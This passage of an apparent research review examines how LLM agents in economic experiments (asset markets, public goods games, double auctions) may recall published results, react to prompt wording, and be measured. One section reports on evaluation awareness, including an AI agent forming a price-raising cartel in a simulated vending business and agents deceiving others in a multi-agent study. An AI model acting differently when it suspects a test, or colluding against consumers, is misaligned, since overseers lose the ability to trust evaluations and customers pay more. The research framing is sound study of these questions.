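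Their defense also doesn't extend to the main economic experiments. They chose the naming game partly because no theory or earlier result specifies which name should win, whereas asset markets and public goods games have both a known theoretical answer and a famous human result. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that this can be a problem in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. When they informally questioned models about that game in early 2024, most gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

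### What fifteen forecasting models knew

Saxena and colleagues checked for contamination in the forecasting market, where the correct price is 60 and prices in human bubbles often approach 1,000. They searched the agents' explanations for their forecasts for telltale words, such as the original researchers' names. They also showed each model the instructions and asked it to identify the experiment, its main result, and how high the bubbles went. They asked each question five times.

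| Model | Telltale words in its explanations | Named the experiment | Knew the main result | Its own markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always bubbles |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always 60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | Yes | Yes | Close to 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Yes | Yes | No bubbles, biased forecasts |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | No | No | Yes | Close to 60 |
| Ten others | No | No | No | Bubbles in four of the ten |

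The models in the last row are mostly small or older ones. None of the 15 models correctly stated how high the human bubbles went, and most answers were between 100 and 300.

Most of the telltale words appeared only once or twice in o3's 1,800 explanations. "Laboratory" appeared 311 times, but in discussions of how to earn more, not in attempts to copy human participants. Gemini-3-Flash used "previous results" and "Rational Expectations" fewer than 11 times each. But an agent can use knowledge of the experiments without mentioning it, so the search could have missed many cases.

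Saxena and colleagues conclude that contamination did not drive the models' main behavior. The table supports this conclusion for imitation of the human result, since only one of the five models familiar with the result produced bubbles, compared with four of the ten that showed no sign of familiarity. Qwen3-14B, whose behavior was closest to people's, was among the ten. The question about the bubble's height adds little evidence, because an agent could imitate a bubble without recalling its height. If it recalled only that prices rise far above 60, it could forecast steep increases, and the other agents and the limit on forecasts would determine how high the bubble went.

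The evidence on textbook pricing is less reassuring. All three models that behaved almost rationally knew the experiment's main result, and none of the ten models without that knowledge priced as well. Those three may just be better at arithmetic, since more capable models remember more and calculate better, and the correct price is easy to calculate (3 / 0.05 = 60). But none of the three questions tested whether a model remembered the theoretical solution. Researchers could test this by removing the dividend and interest rate from the instructions and asking for the correct price, because a model could then get 60 only from memory.

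Gemini-3-Flash mentioned a price formula it had not been given, which is direct evidence that it used prior knowledge. In a market with five trend followers, however, it adapted to them instead of following the human price path from 2008. Saxena and colleagues compare this to a human trader using past experience. In that market, contamination gave Gemini-3-Flash an information advantage over Qwen3-14B but did not determine its behavior.

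### Can a market effect be a memory?

Ouyang and Sui faced the same question about their asset market, where agents chased trends and sold shares that had gained value. They acknowledge that the models' training data include finance textbooks and accounts of the original bubble experiment. They don't claim to settle it, but they give three reasons to think the agents were doing more than copying this material.

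Some of the patterns exist only at the level of the market. For example, a surplus of bids predicted a higher price in the next period, a pattern no single agent could have produced alone. This rules out an agent reciting the whole price path, but not agents whose individual choices come from memory. Suppose that 20 agents have all read that prices in this experiment tend to rise at first, and each bids 16 for a share worth 14. The price goes up, and the agents see this and bid more. They are responding to each other's bids, but the bubble started from something they remembered.

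The agents also responded to changes in their prompts. Prices rose when the prompt encouraged trend following and fell when the prompt discouraged it. Agents repeating a fixed script would not have changed their behavior, but agents drawing on the behavioral finance literature would have, because textbooks describe how trend followers act.

Ouyang and Sui's remaining argument is that the models would have behaved alike if they had all learned the same template, but results ranged from almost no mispricing with DeepSeek V3 to large bubbles with Llama 3.1 70B. Contamination could even be a cause of these differences. Companies train their models on different texts and in different ways, so one model may reproduce the correct price from its training data while another reproduces the human bubble.

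Researchers could run a better test by showing agents invented practice rounds in which the price fell from 20 to 14, then asking for a forecast in the first real period. An agent that follows trends should predict a further fall, an agent that calculates should predict 14, and an agent replaying the usual bubble should predict a rise. This would require changing only a few lines of the published prompts.

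### When does contamination matter?

Recognition is most damaging when researchers use models as stand-ins for people. They usually judge a stand-in by whether it reproduces known human results, then use it to predict new ones. If the known results were in the model's training data, passing that check is weak evidence that its predictions are accurate. For this reason, Saxena and colleagues warn against using o3 as a stand-in, even though its markets produce bubbles, and consider Qwen3-14B a safer choice.

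According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), Horton argued that models' training data probably includes many experiments, but that models do not overfit to the results, since their answers stay consistent when the details change. This is a reasonable reply to the worry that a model has memorized exact figures, but it doesn't address a model that has learned the general finding, since its answers would also stay consistent.

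Recognition is a smaller concern when the experiments are used to evaluate models. A bank that lets Gemini-3-Flash trade gets a trader that has read about bubbles, so it is appropriate to test the model with that knowledge. Removing it would mean testing an agent that nobody uses. Similarly, Ouyang and Sui say that the effects on a market are the same whether an AI trader "truly" has a bias or only reproduces one.

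This argument works only if the knowledge helps as much in real markets as in the test. An agent that remembers the answer is 60 and an agent that divides the dividend by the interest rate get the same score in the forecasting market, but only the second can value an asset that no textbook discusses.

There is some evidence that remembered skill can fail in this way. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that perfectly solved the textbook games they gave it. They then gave it games with random payoffs and no names or stories, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model had to say how often each player should choose each action. It succeeded in 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five, even though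 they counted the best of four attempts. A simple rule, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, solved 72 percent of the two-action games. Showing the model three solved examples reduced its success on those games from 34 to 10 percent.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the model was recalling answers instead of working them out. But part of the drop may have occurred because choosing an action in the prisoner's dilemma is easier than finding the right mix of actions for two players. After training on random examples, the same model solved all of the smallest games, so it could learn to solve them. The result is a warning about small models and may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, which handle far harder mathematics.

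*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) also found that models played decently in familiar positions and much worse in unfamiliar ones. But a study of disguised tic-tac-toe found that models often kept playing well when they no longer named the game.

### Do agents behave differently when they suspect a test?

An agent can suspect that it is being tested without recognizing the particular experiment. It may never have heard of public goods games and still guess that four players exchanging tokens for ten rounds aren't doing real business. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways of measuring this awareness. Researchers can ask a model whether a situation is a test, which measures whether it can tell. They can also look for cases where the model mentions a test on its own,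 which gives some indication of whether it was thinking about being tested at the time.

The best-known example in a simulated market comes from Vending-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Researchers at Andon Labs thought the model had probably worked out that it was in a simulation and that this contributed to its behavior, according to V2 Radio's *Claude Opus 4.6*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* also reports that the model indicated it knew. But the model was also instructed to do whatever it took to make money, so it might have formed the cartel anyway. To test whether recognizing the simulation made a difference, Andon Labs would have to vary the signs of a simulation while keeping the instruction the same.

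*Trilemma* (November 2026) made a more systematic comparison, though not in an economic game. It put open-weight models, including DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, in groups of five agents that had to choose among honesty, keeping a secret and finishing a task. Of 350 agents, 90 wrote that they suspected an evaluation, and 34 of those described the situation outright as a test. Another 38 treated the environment as simulated without suspecting an evaluation. Suspecting an evaluation did not change whether the agents deceived others or how they did it.

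Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes studies in which researchers strengthened or weakened models' awareness of being tested. In some of these studies, behavior changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In one set of open-weight reasoning models, adding or deleting sentences about a test had at most a small effect. Models that mention tests more often tend to behave more safely, but the same training could produce both.

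All of these comparisons may miss awareness that a model doesn't express. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested in its evaluations, and treated that rate as a lower limit. If some of the 222 agents in *Trilemma* that expressed no awareness also suspected a test, the two groups were more alike than they appeared, which would make a real effect of suspicion harder to detect.

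No published study appears to have measured how awareness of being tested affects agents' behavior in a double auction, an asset market or a public goods game. Preventing that awareness would be difficult because the prompts openly describe points, players and a fixed number of rounds. Human participants also know they are in an experiment, so the awareness doesn't make the comparison with people unfair, but it does make it harder to predict what an agent will do with its owner's money. A first step would be to run the public goods game with three versions of the prompt, each with one added sentence saying that the game is a test, that the tokens will become real payments, or something irrelevant of the same length. If contributions didn't differ between versions, the concern would be much weaker.

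### Changing the numbers

The easiest way to protect against memorized answers is to change the numbers so that those answers are wrong. Suppose that in the constant-value asset market the dividend is 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability, so it averages 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the buyback price is 18 instead of 14. With interest still at 5 percent, the share is worth 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 in every period, and an agent that relies on the memorized value of 14 will undervalue it by 22 percent.

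This version still has a weakness, because an agent can get the right answer by copying the buyback price from its instructions. Raising the buyback price to 30 prevents that. With k dividends left, the share is worth

V = 18 + (30 − 18) / 1.05ᵏ.

In a 20-period market, the value starts at 22.52, reaches 25.37 when ten dividends are left, and is 29.43 just before the last one. An agent's estimate in the first period then shows where it probably came from:

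| First-period estimate | Likely source |
|---|---|
| 14 | Memory of the published experiment |
| 18 | Dividend divided by interest, ignoring the buyback |
| 22.52 | A correct calculation |
| 30 | The buyback price copied from the instructions |

The instructions must not state the value, as Ouyang and Sui's instructions did. The change makes the value rise over time, so the human results from the constant-value market are no longer the right comparison. Researchers who want to compare agents with people could use the version with a value of 18 and accept that some agents will copy that value.

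Changing the numbers doesn't stop an agent from imitating a general pattern. An agent that has read that people overpay can overpay for a share worth 22.52 as easily as for one worth 14. Detecting this requires a variant where the famous pattern would be a mistake, such as the crop version of the forecasting market, where people settle near 60 instead of producing bubbles. GPT-4 also behaved differently in the two versions, which suggests that it wasn't producing bubbles by default, although it could have read about both versions.

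### Disguising the game or inventing a new one

Barrie and Törnberg doubted that disguises would work, since a model can recognize a game's structure even when unusual symbols replace the names. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested this with tic-tac-toe. Their lightest disguise removed the game's name and replaced X and O with B and W. Three models with available recognition figures still named the game in 83 to almost 100 percent of their reasoning summaries.

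A deeper disguise turned tic-tac-toe into a number game. Two players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. The games are equivalent because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30.

| Model | Best moves, ordinary game | Best moves, number game | Named tic-tac-toe in the number game |
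|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 79% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96% | 99% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 78% | 54% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game least often and played slightly better in the number game than in the ordinary version. GPT-OSS 120B named it most often and played much worse. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 122B played at least as well in the number game as in the ordinary version. So naming the game had little to do with playing it well, at least for a game this simple. The models may have recognized the game more often than their summaries show.

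The public goods game allows a similar disguise. Each agent could choose a number x from 0 to 20 and earn

20 − 0.6x + 0.4 × (the sum of the other three agents' numbers).

These are the usual payoffs, but the prompt no longer mentions a group, a project or a contribution. If agents that had been giving half now chose zero, they might have failed to recognize the experiment, or they might have been responding to the word "contribute" in the original version. To tell which, researchers would need a third version with an unfamiliar story in which the choice is still clearly about helping the group.

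Translating or rewording the standard instructions is a weaker option. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models can benefit from having seen a test even when researchers later paraphrase or translate it.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model could have seen, but point out that it is hard to find one that is also worth studying. This is easier when the goal is to evaluate agents, because a researcher can generate random payoff tables, as Nie and colleagues did, and calculate the correct answers. However, random games lack the decades of human results that made the classic experiments attractive. Studies that use agents as surrogates for people need such results, so researchers would have to run the new game with people and keep the data unpublished until they had tested the models. This is expensive, and each set of results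 is useful only for models trained before its publication.

### Checking the training data and the model's internals

Searching a model's training data for the experiment would give much stronger evidence than asking the model. Most companies keep this data secret, so the method can't be used on the closed models that most people would use as traders. But the research institute Ai2 publishes the data for its OLMo models. One of them, OLMO3-7B-Think, produced bubbles in all of Saxena and colleagues' runs and showed no sign of recognizing the experiment. If a search of its training data found neither the 2008 paper nor summaries of it, the bubbles would be very unlikely to come from memory of that experiment, though the data would still include writing about bubbles in real markets.

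When researchers have access to a model's internals, they can also look for signs of recognition that don't appear in the text. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studied a model that played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without being told the game's name or the opponent's strategy. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers estimated from its internal state how strongly it believed that the opponent always cooperates. Estimating in a similar way whether a model takes a market for a known experiment would show when recognition occurs and whether the model's bids change at that point.

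Even then, both could change because of a common cause, so the most informative test would interfere with recognition itself. Anthropic did something similar when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 for deception and other misbehavior while inhibiting its internal representations of being evaluated. In a public goods game, researchers could suppress the representation of "this is a known experiment" in some groups and an unrelated representation in others. If only the first intervention changed contributions, recognition would be part of the cause. The comparison groups matter because any interference can make a model worse at the game, and an agent confused about its payoffs might also contribute a different amount.

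## How much do results depend on the way an experiment is set up?

Even an agent that has never read about an experiment responds to the exact prompt and program it is given. Instructions for people don't specify how many past rounds to remember or how long to think, because people bring their own memory and judgment. With LLM agents, the experimenter has to choose these settings, and careful teams choose differently. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published experiments and found little agreement in how they were set up. Three used a temperature of 0, the least random setting, and five used 1. Four promised the model hypothetical payment, six didn't, and two did so only for some tasks. Only four reported how often the model failed to give a valid answer.

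### Wording and answer format

Wang and colleagues then tested several of these setup choices on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 100 simulations per condition. In their first case study, a model made 25 decisions about dividing 100 points, either between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, or between itself and another player. They scored the consistency of these decisions from 0 to 1, where 1 means a single set of preferences could explain them all. Putting all 25 questions in one prompt, instead of asking them one by one, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.980 to 0.739 in the accounts task and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.968 to 0.756 in the sharing task. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed above 0.99 either way.

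The second case study covered five decisions from four games, including the ultimatum game and one round of a public goods game. When the researchers replaced free answers with a list of 21 options, answers changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision, or 55 percent. Some of this change was unavoidable because the list went from $0 to $100 in steps of $5. GPT-4o could not choose $1, the minimum it had said it would accept in all 100 free-answer simulations of the ultimatum game. Giving the model a persona, such as an occupation or an age, changed answers in 36 percent of comparisons overall but only 12.5 percent in the public goods game.

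These percentages count every statistically significant change, however small. Counted this way, the single long prompt affected six of eight comparisons in the first case study, but two of those effects were rises from 0.994 to 1.000 for GPT-4o and from 0.999 to 1.000 for DeepSeek-V3. A figure such as 55 percent therefore shows how often the answer format had a statistically significant effect, but not how large the effect was.

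Some results hardly depend on wording. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) used 36 versions of a prompt to test how models weigh money now against money later, and the score varied little.

The labels and order of the options can matter too, but researchers don't always vary them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the options were always called A and B, with A first, and the study lists this as an unresolved question. A was also the cooperative choice in all four games, so a model that simply preferred the first option would have looked cooperative in every one.

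### Goals and roles

These tests involved single decisions, so they can't show what a change of prompt does to a group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using newer models and a game similar to the public goods game. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each, and each contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys it all with a known probability. When that probability is zero, they keep what they have left either way, so any contribution is wasted.

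The original prompt says that the group "must" reach the target and calls the loss a "disaster", but it gives the agents no goal. A second version uses neutral language. A third uses the same neutral language but also tells each agent that only its own final payoff matters to it. The table shows how many of its 40 units the average agent contributed when there was no risk, with ten games per version.

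| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and own payoff as goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

For three of the five models, the stated goal affected the results far more than the tone did. Claude Haiku 4.5 could appear generous in one study and selfish in another because of a single instruction. Huynh and colleagues tested only one phrasing of the goal and no version in which the group's payoff mattered, so it is unclear whether the agents needed this particular goal or just a clear one.

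Wording affected some models more than others. With a risk of 10 or 90 percent, removing two hints about splitting the target equally raised Qwen3-235B's average contribution from 18.4 to 34.7 units. One rewording of the prompt lowered Grok 4.20's average contribution from 35.1 to 20.6 units, while another lowered it only to 31.8. None of these changes shifted the other three models' average contributions by as much as one unit.

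The average contribution can stay about the same across prompts while the group goes from reaching its target to missing it. Six agents who contribute 20 units each reach the target of 120 exactly, but if they contribute 18.4 each, they raise only about 110 and fail. Under the original prompt, Qwen3-235B's agents usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. How often they skipped the last contribution varied widely between prompts.

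Prompts can also assign a strategy. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a stock market simulator in which GPT-4o agents play roles such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker (a trader who offers both to buy and to sell). The agents stuck to their assigned strategies even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira concludes that the models follow instructions rather than pursuing profit by default. A bubble in such a market may therefore reflect little more than the roles the experimenter assigned.

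In two of the simulator's scenarios, a share worth $28 started trading at either $14 or $56. Over 15 rounds, the price rose toward $28 after the low start but stayed far above it after the high start. Lopez-Lira suggests that the agents correct undervaluation better than overvaluation. However, two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic and none were told to be pessimistic, which could produce the same asymmetry. Replacing the two optimists with ordinary investors would test this explanation.

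### Memory, reasoning and temperature

Saxena and colleagues tested whether their forecasting results depended on memory and temperature by letting agents see none, two or four of their own earlier answers, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Qwen3-14B formed a bubble in 56 of 58 runs, while Gemini-3-Flash and OLMO3-7B-Instruct never did. The results seem robust to both settings, but every agent could still see the complete price history, and shortening that history may matter more. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* cites an earlier finding that agents need at least three past periods to reproduce broad market trends, and Ouyang and Sui showed their agents exactly three.

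Reasoning had a much larger effect than either setting, since turning it off eliminated Qwen3-14B's bubbles. Temperature seems to matter least. Wang and colleagues found that it didn't affect how consistent choices were, and setting it to zero changed each model's average contribution by at most 0.3 units in the game with the catastrophe. But in the mixed forecasting market, late bubbles appeared only at the highest temperature.

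Researchers can't always control the temperature. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) notes that GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2 accept only their default of 1.0, and that the documentation for Kimi K2.5 lists its temperature as fixed. The researchers had asked for 0.5, but the service they used to access the models didn't report which temperature it applied, so those three models may have run at a different one.

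### Turns, clocks and matching rules

In a market, the program also sets the order in which agents act. Lopez-Lira's simulator shuffles this order every round so that the same agent doesn't always make the opening offer, because opening offers had a strong influence in the double auctions. The rule for ending a round also affects results, as the 300-turn cap on GPT-5.4's slow traders showed.

Matching rules can change the price even when the agents place the same orders. Suppose a buyer bids 18 and a seller asks 12 for a share worth 14. A program that splits the difference reports a price of 15. If offers arrive one at a time and trades happen at the standing offer, the price is 18 when the buyer came first and 12 when the seller did. In Ouyang and Sui's call auction, one share could trade at either 12 or 18, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. The same two orders could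 therefore be counted as a bubble or as underpricing. The problem should be smaller in a market with many orders close together, but some of these experiments have only three buyers and three sellers.

### When is a high price a bubble?

By Ouyang and Sui's definition, a share worth 14 is in a bubble if it trades at 15, but by Saxena and colleagues' definition, its price would have to stay above 70, five times its value, for three periods.

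There is no standard definition of a bubble. Saxena and colleagues compared theirs with a rule from Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, which requires the average price over the whole market to exceed twice the value. They tried 19 versions of the two rules on 188 runs, and every pair of versions agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa above 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). But most of these markets either shot up toward 1,000 or stayed near 60, so almost any dividing line would have sorted them the same way. Moderate bubbles are harder to classify. The people in Henning and colleagues' markets paid an average of 31.31 for a share worth 14. A market that stayed at that price throughout would be a bubble under Kopányi-Peuker and Weber's rule but not under Saxena and colleagues' stricter one.

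A fixed multiple also works badly when the value declines. In the standard asset market, five times the value is $18 in the first period, more than any trader has in cash, but only $1.20 just before the last dividend.

### What each measure misses

Reporting the size of the mispricing avoids the choice of a threshold, but every measure of size leaves something out. Mean squared error, which both asset market studies reported, treats prices that are too high and too low alike. Relative deviation averages the percentage distance and keeps the sign:

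RD = (1/T) Σ (pₜ − f) / f,

where T is the number of periods, pₜ the price in period t and f the fundamental value. Three invented markets, each with 16 periods and a share worth 14, show how the two differ:

| Price path | Mean squared error | Relative deviation | Highest price | Periods above 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 | 4 | +14% | 16 | 16 |
| Alternates between 12 and 16 | 4 | 0% | 16 | 8 |
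| 14, except for one period at 22 | 4 | +4% | 22 | 1 |

Mean squared error can be the same for a lasting overvaluation, random noise and a single spike. In relative deviation, high and low prices cancel out, so a market that is wrong in every period can get a perfect score. Saxena and colleagues found a relative deviation of only 2 percent in R1-Distill-Llama-8B's forecasting markets, but prices were off by 14 percent on average when they ignored the sign of each error.

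Relative deviation also gives a lot of weight to very high prices. An alternative, geometric deviation, averages ratios instead:

GD = exp[(1/T) Σ ln(pₜ / f)] − 1.

If the price is half the value in one period and double the value in the next, relative deviation is +25 percent and geometric deviation is zero. The choice of measure can change how models compare. The o3-mini and OLMO3-7B-Think markets are about equally overpriced by relative deviation (6.17 and 6.08), but the o3-mini markets are much more overpriced by geometric deviation (4.26 against 2.54).

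Henning and colleagues reported the correlation between agents' prices and the average human price path, which doesn't depend on the size of a bubble. Suppose that human prices average 20, 40, 60 and 30 in four periods, and agents trade at 14.2, 14.4, 14.6 and 14.3. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the agents never paid more than 0.6 above the asset's value of 14. A bubble as large as the human one that peaked a few periods late would have a much lower correlation. None of these measures shows whether anyone traded, which is why DeepSeek V3 could get a nearly perfect score in a market with almost no trade.

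Averaging over models can also give a result that fits none of them. If 12 models keep the price at 14 while two reach a peak of 35, the average peaks at 17, showing a small bubble that none of the 14 models produced. The same can happen within one set of runs. About half the runs in the mixed forecasting market had a bubble, so an average price path would describe neither half well.

### How many markets are enough?

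A market with 20 agents and 30 periods produces 600 sets of orders but only one price path. Agents in the same market react to the same prices, so their decisions are not independent pieces of evidence. If the decisions of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. The unit of observation for a claim about markets is therefore the market, and for a public goods game it is the group. Huynh and colleagues follow this rule and calculate their margins of error from whole games. Ouyang and Sui follow it when they test whether excess bids predict price changes. But their analysis of the disposition effect, with 65,303 observations, allows only for similarities among the decisions of one agent, not among agents in the same market. Its margins of error are probably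 too narrow.

Counting markets makes many of these studies look small. Suppose that a model forms a bubble with probability q in each run. The chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest q that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95 percent confidence, solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a bubble | Highest bubble rate still plausible |
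|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

Henning and colleagues ran three markets per model, so a model that showed no bubbles might still form them in more than half of its markets. GPT-5 Mini had no bubbles in six forecasting markets, which is consistent with a bubble rate of up to 39 percent. This calculation uses only the number of bubbles, and other evidence can justify more confidence. For example, Gemini-3-Flash's agents forecast exactly 60 in every period of all six runs, so a bubble in the next run would be surprising.

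Comparing two versions of an experiment takes even more runs. If a bubble forms in 5 of 10 runs with one prompt and in 1 of 10 with another, a difference at least that large would occur about 14 percent of the time even if the prompt had no effect (Fisher's exact test).

More runs of a single prompt don't reveal how much the result depends on that prompt. Suppose that average contributions vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 tokens, and between runs of the same wording also by 2 tokens. With k wordings and n runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

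√(2²/k + 2²/(kn)).

Spreading fifty runs evenly across five wordings gives a standard error of 0.94 tokens, compared with 2.02 tokens when all fifty use the same wording.

### A minimum specification

Researchers have built several tools for more systematic tests. *EconEvals* has models handle purchasing, scheduling and pricing for 100 periods, at three levels of difficulty, with a known best action in every period. For choices without a correct answer, such as efficiency against equality, it reports what the model chooses, how consistently it chooses, and how well it does the same task when given one clear goal. That last score would be useful in public goods games, where an agent may contribute little because it can't handle the payoffs. Quizzing the agent is not enough, because its answers may not match its play. When Huynh and colleagues questioned agents in the game with the catastrophe,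 GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually knew which strategy paid more at each level of risk, but they contributed nearly the same amount at low and high risk.

Most of *EconEvals* tests one agent at a time, although one part puts several sellers in a market. FAIRGAME is built for games between agents and makes it easy to vary the model, the language and the persona. Struski and colleagues' public code provides a real double auction with a known equilibrium. Lopez-Lira's open-source simulator includes simple rule-based traders as benchmarks and records every order. Combining the strengths of these tools suggests a minimum specification for results that other teams can compare:

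1. Publish the rules as code, including the order of moves, the end of a round, the matching and tie-breaking rules, and everything an agent sees from earlier rounds.
2. Write at least five neutral wordings of the instructions, as *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) does with several for the dictator game, and vary the labels and order of any options. A different goal is a separate treatment, not another wording.
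3. Run simple programs under the same rules. These could be random traders in a double auction, Duffy and Ünver's programs in an asset market, and imitators of conditional cooperators in a public goods game.
4. Run each model at least 50 times per treatment, ten times with each wording, and publish the result of every run.
5. Report the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the reasoning effort, the temperature and the share of invalid answers. "GPT-4o-2024-11-20" identifies a model, while "GPT-4o" does not.
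6. Choose the measures and thresholds before the first run, and calculate them for each market before averaging. For an asset market, these should include the average deviation with and without its sign, the highest price and the number of shares traded.

The number of model calls an experiment needs depends on its design. Fifty runs of a public goods game with four agents and ten rounds take 2,000 calls, while the forecasting market takes about 15,000 and Smith's double auction takes up to 75,000. A team that can't make this many calls should reduce the number of runs per wording before the number of wordings. In the example above, four runs of each of five wordings would raise the standard error only from 0.94 to 1.00 tokens. Fewer runs would, however, leave more uncertainty about rare events, because 20 runs without a bubble are still consistent with a bubble rate of up to 14 percent.

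## Are human results the right standard of comparison?

Researchers judge many AI results by comparing them with human results. Henning and colleagues called their agents rational in an experiment where people had paid more than twice what a share was worth. An agent that gives half its tokens in every round looks odd mainly because people don't keep giving that much. These judgments therefore depend on how reliable the human results are.

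### Which human results hold up

There is very strong evidence that prices in double auctions converge to equilibrium when the traders are human. *Competitive Market Behavior* (Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues, 2023) covers 104 markets with more than 1,700 people, and prices reached equilibrium after a handful of trading periods. Early prices were typically too low, partly because buyers at first bargained more aggressively than sellers. Prices in GPT-5.4 mini's markets instead started too high, at $2.33 when the equilibrium was $2.00, unlike those in most human markets.

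Human efficiency varies more. Traders in ordinary classroom sessions, which often last only a period or two and usually don't pay the students, realize about 80 percent of the possible gains on average. GPT-5.4 mini reached 91 percent in its fifth round, which is below the best human results but above the classroom average.

Findings about asset markets have fared much worse. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) ran preregistered replications of 17 published claims, using 166 new markets and 1,544 participants. Of the 14 claims that were statistically significant in the original studies, only three held up. The new effects averaged 2.9 percent of the size of the original ones.

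The replications also produced bubbles, and they confirmed that experience reduces bubbles and that traders with better cognitive skills earn more. They did not support several explanations of why some groups have larger bubbles than others, including the traders' emotions, their self-control and the share of women among them. If "emotional" prompts don't enlarge a bubble among AI agents, that doesn't show that the agents differ from people, because the human effect may not exist.

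Another well-known market result is also fragile. In 1988, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder reported that a market can combine traders' scattered information, so that the price reflects what they know collectively. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* reports that a larger replication mostly failed, although markets with a modified design did combine the information.

*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies of public goods games, with 711 groups. Contributions were higher when each token returned more to its contributor, when members could communicate and when groups stayed together. These patterns are useful to look for in AI groups, but because human contributions vary with the conditions, there is no single human level to compare against.

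### How much of the human bubble is confusion?

A bubble among people is a strange standard for AI agents if it comes from misunderstanding the task. *Thar she bursts* (Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl, 2011) studied markets where a share's value declines, and its questionnaire showed that participants expected the value to stay constant. Prices stayed closer to the share's value when the instructions described it as stock of a depletable gold mine. People understand that a mine is worth less as the gold runs out, whereas the word "stock" alone suggests something that keeps its value. The dividends were the same under both descriptions, so people, like language models, can be sensitive to wording.

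Kirchler and colleagues also found that a declining share value led to overpricing when the ratio of cash to share value rose. This ratio rises automatically in the standard market, because dividends add to the traders' cash while the shares lose value. With common starting amounts, the traders' cash is worth 2.8 times their shares in the first period and about 56 times in the last.

Confusion could explain why bubbles occur even when nobody can speculate. Tucker and Xu (2024), in *Nonspeculative Bubbles Revisited*, repeated an earlier experiment in which some participants could only buy and others could only sell, so a buyer could never resell a share. Large bubbles formed anyway. From the seventh period on, the average price was higher than the most a share could still pay in dividends. In that period, a share had nine dividends left, worth 216 units of cash on average and 540 at most,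 so a buyer who paid more than 540 was certain to lose money.

Tucker and Xu nevertheless doubt that the experiment rules out speculation as a cause of ordinary bubbles. Buyers started with cash and no shares, so they could only buy, which may have pushed prices up. In other work, Tucker and Xu removed the motive to speculate while leaving traders free to buy and sell, and the bubbles disappeared. Researchers have not settled how much of the usual bubble comes from confusion and how much from speculation.

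The kind of asset also matters. Luengo, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Communication in Asset Market Experiments*, ran 72 markets with eight students each at a Chinese university. They kept the ratio of cash to share value the same across three kinds of asset. The table shows how far the price was above or below the share's value, on average, as a percentage of the average value. The intervals are calculated from the published standard deviations.

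| Asset | Mispricing without chat | 95% interval | Mispricing with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining value | 34% | 13–55% | 49% |
| Constant value, no interest on cash | 61% | 11–111% | 39% |
| Constant value, with interest on cash | 100% | 66–134% | 59% |

The declining value did not cause more mispricing than the simple constant one, which fits poorly with the confusion explanation. Luengo and colleagues explained the value in detail and quizzed participants before trading began, which may have cleared up the confusion that Kirchler and colleagues found.

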